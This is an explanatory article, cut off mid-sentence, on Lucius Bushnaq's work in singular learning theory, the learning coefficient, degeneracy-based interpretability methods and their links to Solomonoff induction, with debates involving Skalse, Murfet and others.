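# Lucius Bushnaq on singular learning theory and why neural networks generalise

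## What does singular learning theory say about why neural networks generalise?

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are such models, and in recent years a group of AI safety researchers has used SLT to study why they generalise, meaning why they do well on data they were not trained on. One of these researchers is Lucius Bushnaq, who has a PhD in physics and entered AI safety in 2022 through AI Safety Camp, a training programme. He has worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a trained network computes and how, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire.

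Bushnaq came to the theory with a puzzle, which he describes in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (2024), an edited chat with the researchers Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob. In 2020 he could not have written down a practical algorithm for general intelligence, mainly because he did not see how any algorithm could generalise "at all, ever, even a little bit". A vast number of rules fit any set of observations, and most of them go wrong on the next observation. When he first watched an explainer video on deep learning, he assumed that somebody must have solved this problem, and he kept rewatching the video to find the solution. He never found it, because deep learning fits a big function to old data and has no explicit step for making that function work on new data.

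Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory who had himself worked on generalisation, puts numbers on the same puzzle. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, imagines fitting a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points. That leaves some 450,000 degrees of freedom, and the curve should be useless between the points. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, reads new digits well. It could have done otherwise: if someone puts random labels on the test images, the same network can often fit those too. (One reader objected that polynomials are not so hopeless, since in many regression tasks adding ever higher degrees eventually improves the predictions again.)

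### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss at each point measures how badly the network with those parameters predicts the data. Ordinary training starts at a random point and moves step by step towards lower loss. Watanabe's theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that considers all the points at once. This learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the whole space, and reweights each point by how well it predicted the data. If the loss is the average negative log probability per data point, then after n data points the learner has multiplied the weight of a point with loss L by e^(−nL). The reweighted distribution is the posterior.

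A solution's share of the posterior therefore depends on how well it fits and on how many parameter settings implement it, or nearly do. Degeneracy is the freedom to change the parameters with little or no effect on what the network computes. Some of this freedom exists at almost every parameter setting. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, and doubling the weights into such a unit while halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Other freedom exists only at particular solutions. If all the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value without changing the function.

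To measure this freedom, take a solution with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds that minimum by less than ε. Watanabe proved that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Halve ε, and the volume shrinks by a factor of roughly 2^λ, so a small λ means that plenty of room remains even at a strict threshold.

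The introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* works through simple cases (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ). With one parameter w and loss w², the settings below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With d such parameters they form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume goes as ε^(d/2), and λ is d/2. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A parameter with loss w⁴ gives λ = 1/4 and behaves like half a parameter. So twice λ acts as an effective parameter count, which can be fractional and never exceeds the real count. The w⁴ case also shows why the curvature at the minimum is an incomplete guide: the second derivative there is zero, though the parameter plainly does something. (Bushnaq later proved a bound on how much such flat directions can add.)

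Different solutions in the same network can have different values of λ. The value around one solution is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers estimate it by sampling parameter settings near those of a trained network. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares algorithms for this kind of sampling and reports obtaining useful local information in models with up to about 100 million parameters.

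### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data, so lower is better. Its leading terms follow from the volume law by a rough argument. After n data points, only settings within about 1/n of the region's best loss L still carry much weight. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and each of them has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiply the two, take the negative logarithm, and the result is

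F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term is the cost of fitting badly and the second the cost of complexity.

Classical statistics has a similar formula, the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). With the same scaling, it is nL + (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. Its derivation assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction from the minimum, and the integral behind it breaks down when some directions are flat. Watanabe's formula has λ in place of d/2. In a comment under his post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024), Bushnaq used this difference to explain why a network can have more parameters than data points and still generalise. He wrote that people thought this made no sense because their intuitions came from the BIC, which does not apply to these architectures and implied that such a model would inevitably overfit. A network with a million parameters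 and a λ of 20 has the same complexity penalty as an ordinary model with 40 parameters.

Suppose one network contains two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50; solution B fits slightly worse, with a loss of 0.012, but has λ = 20. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are:

| Data points | Solution A | Solution B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
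| 180,000 | 2,405 | 2,402 | nearly level |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

At 10,000 data points, the Bayesian learner puts almost all its weight on B, the simpler and less accurate solution. A overtakes B a little above 180,000 data points, when its better fit outweighs its greater complexity. The BIC would have favoured A at every dataset size, because both solutions are in the same network and so have the same parameter count.

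Watanabe also proved that, as n grows, the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as divergence from the true distribution, approaches λ/n. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, stated this result in a comment that a reader posted under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The free energy formula makes it plausible, since one more data point raises nL + λ log n by about L + λ/n. The first term is the solution's own loss, and the second is the added error from remaining uncertainty about the parameters. At 10,000 data points, L + λ/n is 0.015 for A and 0.014 for B, so B is the better predictor as well as the solution the posterior favours. By the same arithmetic, however, A becomes the better predictor at 15,000 data points, long before the posterior shifts to it.

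These results hold for new data from the same source as the training data, when the number of data points, n, is large enough. Researchers disagree about how large n must be. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob warns that networks have so many dimensions that the approximation can be very inaccurate with finite data, with errors perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring the theory to AI safety, regards this as an empirical question and has reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models.

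### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

Low λ means good generalisation only if some solution with low λ also fits the world. Nothing so far guarantees that such a solution exists, and Skalse's criticism focuses on this gap. He argues that a learner's bias towards some functions over others comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that turns parameter settings into functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide class of maps, so they cannot explain why a neural network's map is a good one.

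Skalse illustrates this with a learning machine that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials of degree four, using products of parameters as coefficients. He designed it so that a complicated polynomial has more free directions around it than a simple one that fits the same data point. Singular learning theory applies fully to this machine, yet the machine is biased towards the wrong answers. It would still learn with enough data, but classical learning theory already explains that, and the mystery is why neural networks generalise from small amounts of data.

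Forré thought the charge was muddled because the learning coefficient, λ, depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together, so the theory does take the map into account. He is right about the definition, but an explanation of generalisation must also show that the maps of real networks give low λ to the functions needed to model real data.

Murfet conceded most of this. He was at the University of Melbourne when the podcast AXRP interviewed him about the theory in 2024, and he works closely with Timaeus, a research organisation that Jesse Hoogland and others founded in 2023 to apply SLT to AI safety. (Bushnaq is not part of Timaeus, but he, Murfet and Hoogland are among the 29 authors of a survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).) In his reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet divided the puzzle in two:

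- How can a model with more parameters than the data seem to warrant generalise well at all, given what the BIC implies?
- Why do neural networks, out of all such models, actually do so on the data people care about?

He thinks the theory comes close to settling the first question, but it remains open whether the large-data limit is appropriate, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of an ordinarily trained network, and whether certain technical hypotheses hold in practice. He claimed very little about the second question. An answer would need something specific to neural networks, and in late 2023 he could list such results only for simple cases, such as shallow networks and deep linear ones. He had met people who believed SLT had resolved the second question, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair. For the time being, he saw the theory's value in understanding phase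 transitions, the abrupt changes networks can undergo as they learn.

Murfet did defend the way the theory reduces the question of why networks generalise. For a closely related measure of error, Watanabe's theorems give L + (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so the question becomes why L, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real step. He said he could not have put his own criticism better than Murfet had, and admitted that the polynomial machine was pathological. He thought that low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that the mathematics does not show this.

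One commenter sketched how singular learning theory might explain generalisation. Suppose a network three units wide generated the data and the learner uses one four units wide. At a perfect fit, the learner has a spare unit whose weights can vary in ways that don't change the function, so λ is lower than it would be if the data had needed all four units. Wide networks would then learn simple data more easily than complicated data. Skalse replied that this amounts to assuming that the bias of networks matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world better than large ones. Any argument of this kind seems to need some such premise.

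Skalse prefers to study the map from parameters to functions directly, because he thinks simple functions have exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones. This approach has experimental support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues estimated an architecture's prior over Boolean functions and combined it with a measure of fit to accurately predict which functions ordinary training finds.

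### Bushnaq on sampling the posterior

Bushnaq's position is closer to Skalse's than you would expect from the labels. In a comment of 28 January 2025, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, he wrote that networks generalise because their architecture assigns exponentially more weight settings to simple functions than to complex ones, and that this is what SLT is about. In Murfet's division, this claim answers the second question, and Watanabe's theorems do not contain it. Murfet had also warned Skalse against reading λ as the size of a large region. The overall volume of a region enters the free energy only as a constant, while λ governs how hard it is to refine a setting that is already almost right. Bushnaq's main support for the stronger claim is an analogy with computer programs, which he later tried to turn into a proof.

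Bushnaq's comment discusses a test of this explanation. If volume alone explains why networks generalise, then Bayesian updating, which weighs volume exactly, should generalise at least as well as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. Bushnaq understood *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) to have found that Bayesian updating generalises worse. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method, to draw networks from the posterior.

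He suspected the sampler. The team checked it by running several independent chains of samples and comparing the variation between chains with the variation within each. The chains agreed well in the networks' predictions, with 91% of the predicted probabilities passing the test on one image dataset and 98% on a set of film reviews, but some parameters failed badly. Bushnaq argued that the check on the weights is the one that matters, because the posterior is a distribution over weights and many weight settings share one function. Chains could move quickly between basins and look well mixed in their predictions, yet spend too little time in the large basins where the simple solutions are. The samples would then over-represent small basins, which he expects to generalise poorly. Murfet replied that this agreed with his own view of the paper.

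But the paper's headline result, reported in its abstract, is that Bayesian networks can achieve significant gains over standard training, which is not the result Bushnaq set out to explain away. On their project page, Izmailov and colleagues list poor performance only for corrupted data, so their finding on ordinary test data is what Bushnaq's picture predicts. His point about the weights still stands, since the team reported that the chains did not mix perfectly, and *From Global to Local* doesn't guarantee that samplers cover the whole posterior either. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020) would have been a better example for him to address, because it did find that the Bayesian posterior predicts systematically worse than simpler methods. The comment does not discuss whether faulty sampling accounts for that result too.

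## How did Bushnaq turn degeneracy into a way of interpreting networks?

Bushnaq's work on degeneracy began with second derivatives rather than learning coefficients. In August 2022 he, Callum McDougall and a co-author posting as Avery asked what makes the basin around a trained network broad, so that the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from the optimum. Many people suspected that networks in broad basins generalise well and that training finds such basins more easily. If so, knowing which internal structures make a basin broad would help predict what networks learn.

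The three took a network with perfect loss and approximated the loss around it by its second derivatives. These form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue of zero means that the loss is flat in that direction, at least to second order. For squared error, the Hessian entry for two parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is proportional to

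Σₓ (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the training inputs x. Their example was f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x. Its derivatives are 1, x and cos x, and they called these functions the network's features. Had the last term been 2θ₂x, two of the features would be multiples of each other. Raising θ₁ by 2 and lowering θ₂ by 1 would then change nothing, and the Hessian would have a zero eigenvalue. So a basin is broad when the network has few independent features, or small ones. The authors hoped that a set of orthogonal features for each layer would also be easier to read than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

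Spencer Becker-Kahn, then a scholar in the SERI MATS research training programme, had several objections. A network usually has many outputs, and the Hessian then also contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. It reduces to the feature products only when these second derivatives form a multiple of the identity matrix, as they do for squared error. He was also unsure what "feature" meant. In the example, the output is linear in the parameters, so each derivative is a fixed function of the input. In a real network, the derivatives depend on all the other parameters, and he did not see why they should be what interpretability researchers mean by features. More broadly, he complained, much as Skalse did about singular learning theory, that the argument uses a few lines of calculus that hold for almost any smooth function and nothing specific to neural networks.

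The Hessian also misses differences that λ captures. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* noted that a loss of w^(2k) has a λ of 1/(2k), but the Hessian at the minimum is the same for w⁴ and w⁴⁰.

### Adapting the learning coefficient

By 2024 Bushnaq had moved to λ. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that idle parameters hide a network's structure. In an attention head, for instance, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so the individual entries tell an observer little. If researchers could rewrite a network with all such freedom removed, the computation should be easier to see. They would first need to measure the freedom, and the standard local learning coefficient (LLC) does not suit that job, for three reasons:

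- Two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions, and the LLC counts both as the same solution.
- The LLC is well defined only at a local minimum, and people often want to interpret networks that have not finished training.
- The LLC describes the limit in which the loss threshold ε goes to zero, so it registers only exact degeneracy. A real network is more like an algorithm plus some noise, and parameter settings that differ only in the noise should count as equivalent.

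To deal with the first two, the team replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with parameters θ and those of the trained network θ*:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Nobody trains on this loss; it only defines a landscape. The trained network sits at a global minimum by construction, however badly it performs, and any other point with zero loss has the same outputs on all the training data. For the third problem they took up a suggestion of Vaintrob's and stopped short of the limit. With V(ε) again the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, they define

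λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

The exponent in the volume law at scale ε is λ(ε). The effective parameter count is 2λ(ε), computed for the behavioural loss.

Their toy example has one parameter and a loss of c²w² + w⁴, with c small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. Well above that loss the quartic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ is near 1/4. Well below it the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/2)/c, and λ is near 1/2. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4) and has c² in the second volume. Both look like slips, and neither affects the two limiting values of λ.) With c = 0.1 the crossover is around 10⁻⁴, and solving for the edge of the low-loss interval gives:

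| Loss scale ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So the same parameter can count as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on ε. How to choose ε is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the question being studied. For example, someone comparing several training runs on one task might use the variation between runs. They also conjecture that a description of the network accurate to within ε, with all redundancy removed, would need exactly this effective number of parameters.

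### Three sources of free directions

The paper then looks for features of a network's internals that create degeneracy. For example, suppose the activations coming into a 10-by-10 weight matrix span only 7 of their 10 dimensions over the whole training set. With the rest of the network held fixed, the weights that act on the other 3 dimensions can take any value, because they only ever multiply zero. That frees 3 × 10 = 30 directions in parameter space.

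Now suppose that the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each of the matrix's 10 results, span only 8 dimensions. To first order, changes in the other two don't affect the output. The loss then curves along at most 7 × 8 = 56 directions, and if the remaining 44 were completely free, the matrix would have at most 56 effective parameters. But the gradients are a less reliable guide than the activations, because a gradient describes the response only at the trained setting. If the output depends on a weight as w², the gradient at w = 0 is zero, yet moving w still changes the output, and the behavioural loss is w⁴. The 30 directions found from the activations don't have this problem.

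The remaining source is synchronised neurons. If two ReLU units switch on and off together on every training input, the layer acts on them as a linear map, so you can mix their incoming weights in positive proportions and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights. A block of three synchronised units has up to 9 free directions, including the 3 ordinary rescalings found in any ReLU network. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom. Some of these directions may already be in the count for low-dimensional activations, so you can't simply add the totals.

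Real activations never have exactly zero variance in a direction, but at a loss scale of ε, directions in which their typical size is below about √ε can count as empty. A more serious worry is that a weight that multiplies zero on the training data may matter on a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues answer that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes such weights towards zero. That helps with low-dimensional activations, but it is less clear that it helps with the other two sources.

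Bushnaq and his co-authors showed how to rewrite fully connected ReLU networks so that they are easier to read. In the rewritten network, each free direction from low-dimensional activations or synchronised neurons removes at least one interaction between variables in neighbouring layers. The procedure needs exact degeneracy, which makes it awkward to use on real networks.

### Modularity and the Interaction Basis

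They also argued that degeneracy should favour modular networks, ones made of parts that interact little, because free directions in separate modules interfere less with each other. With a loss of w₁²w₂², for example, you can change either parameter alone from zero without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, although both directions look free. Free directions in two disconnected modules cannot interfere in this way, so the freedom in each module counts in full. If one module feeds into the other, only changes that don't affect the variables connecting them are sure to stay independent.

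How much freedom a connection removes also depends on its strength. In their rough model, a connecting weight w removes freedom in proportion to 1 − 2 log w/log ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a weight of 1 removes the full amount, a weight of 0.1 removes half, and a weight of 0.01 removes none. They suggest looking for circuits by dividing a network into parts so that this logarithmic measure, summed over the connections between parts, is as small as possible.

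The authors acknowledge that this is a heuristic. It keeps the weights between modules fixed and does not count the free directions that appear when those weights change. Low-loss modular solutions might also be rare, or not exist for some tasks. The authors claim only that modularity lowers the effective parameter count if everything else is equal.

To put the theory to use they proposed the Interaction Basis, a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations. The recipe is as follows:

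1. Find the directions in which the activations vary over the training data, drop those with no variance, and rescale the rest to vary equally.
2. Measure how strongly the network's output responds to each remaining direction, rotate the axes to line up with the strongest responses, drop directions with no effect, and scale the others by their importance.

The resulting basis hardly depends on the starting coordinates. If you apply any invertible linear map to a layer and undo it in the next weights, you normally get the same basis up to reflections. The derivation makes two strong assumptions, that activations and gradients can be averaged separately and that layers are roughly independent. For deep linear networks, a local variant of the basis provably separates the interactions between layers completely. For other networks, Bushnaq and his coauthors could only conjecture that the basis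 would be more interpretable.

### How the basis did in experiments

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested that variant, which uses the next layer's response instead of the final output and takes less compute. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which is essentially the first step of the recipe without the second. To measure how sparsely features interact, they removed as many connections as they could while keeping the model's performance within a set margin of the original.

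The best results came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. In the network the team shows, about 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. The new basis also isolated a single direction separating animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. When the team set that direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had interpreted it correctly.

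On transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the results were mixed. The basis left out more of the directions that do nothing than PCA did. In the middle layer, across five models, about 3 irrelevant features remained, compared with 14 for PCA. Interactions were sparser across the attention layer in every model, but they were sparser across the following layer in only three of the five. The features were not clearly purer than PCA's, and the search for modules worked only sometimes.

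The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the connections only by accepting what they called a relatively large increase in loss, and the same was true of PCA. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others made little sense. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that did not explain what else activated it. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the method gave consistently sparser interactions than PCA did, but the team found no modular structure in either language model.

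Bushnaq and colleagues suspected they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Language models may instead use superposition, storing many rarely active features in overlapping directions, so that no ordinary basis can give each feature its own axis. If so, the experiments are evidence against this way of removing degeneracy, but they don't settle whether degeneracy is linked to structure.

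### Bounding λ with the Hessian

In August 2024 Bushnaq went back to second derivatives. He knew they could not determine λ but wanted to know how far off they could be. For a network with d parameters and a Hessian of rank d₁, meaning that the loss curves along d₁ independent directions, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* gives

d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4.

The lower bound was already known. A commenter sketched a proof in which a change of coordinates near the minimum splits the loss into a quadratic part in d₁ variables and a remainder in the others. The λ values of the two parts add. The quadratic part contributes d₁/2 and the remainder contributes zero or more, so λ is at least d₁/2.

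Bushnaq's upper bound follows from a rescaling argument. The argument uses a box around the minimum with sides proportional to ε^(1/2) in the curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the flat ones. Inside the box, the quadratic terms in the curved directions and the fourth-order terms in the flat ones are of order ε. There are no cubic terms involving only flat directions, because they would make the loss drop below its minimum on one side. The mixed terms are of order ε or smaller. Shrinking the box by a suitable constant factor therefore keeps the loss below ε throughout it, so V(ε) is at least the box's volume. That volume scales as ε to the power d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4, so λ cannot exceed that power. Bushnaq does the same rescaling inside the Bayesian integral, with 1/n in place of ε.

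Bushnaq's first version had a 3 instead of the current 4, and Vaintrob spotted the improvement. Murfet discussed the proof idea with Bushnaq and hadn't seen the bound before, though Bushnaq warned that it might already be in the literature.

The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ reaches the upper bound. With d = 2 and d₁ = 1, λ must lie between 1/2 and 3/4, and its actual value is 3/4. In the 10-by-10 example, removing the 30 completely free directions leaves 70, and the loss curves along at most 56 of them. The bound then allows λ up to 31.5, or 63 effective parameters. The earlier figure of 56 is therefore slightly too low if the gradient-side directions affect the loss at fourth order.

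But the bound helps little when most directions are flat. With a million parameters and a Hessian rank of 1,000, λ could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. Bushnaq thought he could narrow this range with higher-order terms. For example, if the third- and fourth-order terms in the flat directions also vanish, the 4 in the bound becomes a 6. Those terms take a lot of computation, and his early results for a general formula held only under special conditions. Practical use also requires deciding which small eigenvalues count as zero, which again means choosing a noise scale.

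### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq's later interpretability work looks at degeneracy one input at a time. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights storing it may be scattered over several layers, but together they form one direction in parameter space. Moving along that direction changes the output when an input calls for the fact, but not on other inputs. Averaged over all the data, as in λ, the direction would count as an ordinary working parameter, even though it has no effect on most inputs.

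Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. It looks for simple components and tries to use as few as possible to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The justification is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. Braun and colleagues credit research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration. Like the 2024 work, the method searches in parameter space and compares its results with the trained network's own outputs. It drops the Interaction Basis and its limit on the number of features, so it can handle superposition. In three toy models, it recovered the mechanisms the team expected.

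It doesn't use λ to measure simplicity either. It penalises components for the rank of their weight matrices, so a computation spread over several layers scores as more complicated than the same computation in one layer. The team speculated that a version of the LLC might one day provide a measure that doesn't depend on layers.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the 2025 successor, builds components from rank-one pieces of weight matrices and trains a second network to predict which pieces each input needs. It then weakens the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design but also uses an adversary to find the most damaging combination of reductions. This is close to the old idea of a low-loss region, because the output has to stay the same over a whole set of parameter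 settings. Without that requirement, a decomposition could succeed trivially by having a separate component for every training example.

They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, far larger than the toy models of 2025. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Many were readable, including some for closing brackets and one that the team edited by hand to make the model predict surprised-face emoticons. The description is still lossy, since with only the needed pieces switched on, the model did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The freedom also has limits. Adversarial search changed the output moderately after 20 steps but ruined it after 320. Evidently, directions that are harmless individually can do damage together, as in the w₁²w₂² example. The team wants more robustness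 but not perfect robustness, since an adversary can always exploit faint noise in circuits that hardly matter.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) extends the focus on particular inputs by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen part of the data, which needs much less computation.

All these methods still lack a good measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict pieces to rank one and penalise those that many inputs need, but say they have no reason to think this is the best choice. They minimise the description length of the parameters that the network uses on an input, but they want a short description of the computation itself.

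## Is the learning coefficient a measure of program length?

Bushnaq's claim that networks give more room to simple functions rests on an analogy with computer programs, drawn from algorithmic information theory (AIT), which studies complexity and prediction in terms of program lengths. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting anything a computer could generate. It runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Every program gets a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length. As data come in, Bayesian updating takes weight away from programs that predicted badly, and the forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

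No real computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish. But however much data arrives, the method's total expected error, beyond any randomness in the data, stays below about K bits. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that process. Switching to another universal machine raises K by at most the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one.

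### The padding argument

Solomonoff's penalty for length looks like an added assumption with no obvious counterpart in a neural network, but Bushnaq found one by counting programs. Suppose all programs are exactly 30 bits long and equally likely, and the machine ignores whatever comes after the working code. A function that needs 10 bits of code leaves 20 bits free, so 2²⁰ programs (about a million) compute it. A function that needs 20 bits leaves 10 free, so 2¹⁰ programs (1,024) compute it. The uniform prior therefore favours the simpler function by 1,024 to 1, the same ratio as Solomonoff's explicit weights of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰.

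Bushnaq raised a version of this question in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* A one-kilobit program has nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ two-kilobit versions that differ only in dead code, so he asked whether Solomonoff's prior rewards simplicity twice. Commenters explained that it doesn't, because you can pad long programs as well as short ones, and every padded copy is penalised for its length, so padding barely changes the totals. Bushnaq accepted this but was more interested in what happens under a maximum length, where uniform weights give nearly the same result as Solomonoff's. Another reader added that the number of programs grows exponentially with length, so any prior over all of them has to fall at least exponentially, which would make Solomonoff's penalty about the mildest possible.

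This cleared up for Bushnaq how SLT fits with the older theory. A network has a fixed number of parameters, much as the programs in the example have a fixed length, and degenerate directions would correspond to the bits that the machine ignores. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* offers an even closer parallel. It weights each hypothesis by the probability of sampling it at random, and a region's share of parameter space is also a sampling probability.

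### The February 2025 sketch

In *Proof idea* (February 2025), Bushnaq outlined how he might turn the analogy into a theorem. It concerned recurrent networks and transformers that feed their output back in as input, with a uniform prior over the weights. He hoped to prove six claims:

1. A version of Solomonoff induction is the best way to predict labels from inputs. Its total error is at most the length of the shortest program for the process, plus the randomness in each label.
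2. Little is lost by using only programs of one fixed length with a uniform prior, provided that the process has a much shorter program. This is the padding argument.
3. Limits on running time and memory are also tolerable. If some program P predicts the data well within those limits, the bounded method does as well as P, give or take P's length in bits.
4. The choice of universal machine matters little, as in the unbounded theory.
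5. A recurrent network or looped transformer is equivalent to a universal machine with such limits.
6. Therefore, Bayesian learning on these networks is a form of bounded Solomonoff induction.

Bushnaq expected to find proofs of the first two claims in the literature and thought the next two were doable. He knew of proofs related to claim 5, but they replaced the transformer's usual attention function with a simpler one. Claim 6 would then follow immediately.

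He also concluded that the learning coefficient, λ, is "(sort of)" related to K in networks that can loop, but should be closer to circuit complexity in ordinary feedforward networks. Circuit complexity is the size of the smallest fixed circuit of logic gates that computes the function. It can differ enormously from K, because a short program can run for many steps and a circuit needs separate gates for each one.

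Hänni thought the circuit version had gaps of its own. In comments under *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* he said he knew the padding argument for programs but not how to make one for circuits. Without a carefully chosen set-up, a uniform prior over all circuits up to some size might not favour simple functions. A proof would also have to connect real networks to circuits. He suspected that many architectures, such as very wide networks with a particular initialisation, generalise badly even with exact Bayesian learning. By his rough calculations, which he warned might be wrong, these wide networks behave more like a polynomial fit than a search for short circuits. If he's right, a proof has to use some property that those networks lack.

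### Murfet's objection

Murfet replied to *Proof idea* at length, challenging claim 6. He began with a countable list of hypotheses, such as the list of all programs. For any prior, if the true process μ is on the list with prior weight w, Bayesian prediction has a total error of at most log(1/w). K appears only if w is chosen to be 2^(−K), which makes the bound K bits. So the guarantee has two separable parts, a general fact about Bayesian statistics and a choice of prior.

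Network weights are usually treated as continuous, and there the bound changes. For an ordinary model with d parameters it is roughly

log(1/w) + (d/2) log n,

where w is now the prior density at the truth and n is the number of data points. For a neural network, λ takes the place of d/2, as it does in the free energy formula. K can still come in through w, but that term stays constant while the other grows with n. For example, a prior penalty of 100 bits adds about 69 to the bound in natural-log units. With λ = 50 and a million data points, the λ log n term adds about 691. (K could of course be far larger than 100.) Murfet concluded that K is central to Solomonoff induction only because the hypotheses there are countable.

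So Bushnaq could treat the weights as numbers of finite precision and use the countable bound, but then there would be no λ, and K would appear only if he put it into the prior. Treating the weights as continuous gave him ordinary SLT, where K is in a term that hardly matters.

Bushnaq answered that log(1/w) contains K because of the architecture, so nobody has to add it explicitly. A transformer that loops can simulate a universal machine, storing the simulated program in some of its weights. The shorter the program, the more weights are free to vary. Under a uniform prior, the share of weight settings that implement μ therefore falls exponentially with K, just as the number of padded programs does.

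He had a provisional bound for finite precision. Let f be the number of bits per parameter, P the number of parameters needed to build the universal machine, and D the transformer's width, meaning the length of the vector that it passes from layer to layer. If the network can reproduce μ exactly, the total error in bits is at most

f·P + f·(9/2 + 5D/2)·K,

plus small terms. K no longer sits in a constant that precision leaves alone, since f multiplies it. For continuous weights, Bushnaq expected (log n)/2 to replace f. That is plausible, because n data points typically determine a parameter to within about 1/√n, which takes half of log₂ n bits to write down. K would then multiply log n, where λ usually stands.

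### An upper bound on λ

Murfet accepted this argument but pointed out that it gives only an upper bound on λ. Unused program bits leave some weights free, so λ is at most proportional to program length, but it could be much smaller. He had helped prove a similar result four years earlier, and Bushnaq had credited it in 2024 as a version of the padding argument.

In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) made Turing machines continuous so that SLT could apply to them. A Turing machine follows a table that lists a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move for each combination of its internal state and the symbol it is reading. Clift and colleagues replaced each entry with a probability distribution, which the simulating machine samples afresh each time it consults the entry. Ordinary programs are the points where every distribution puts all its probability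 on one value.

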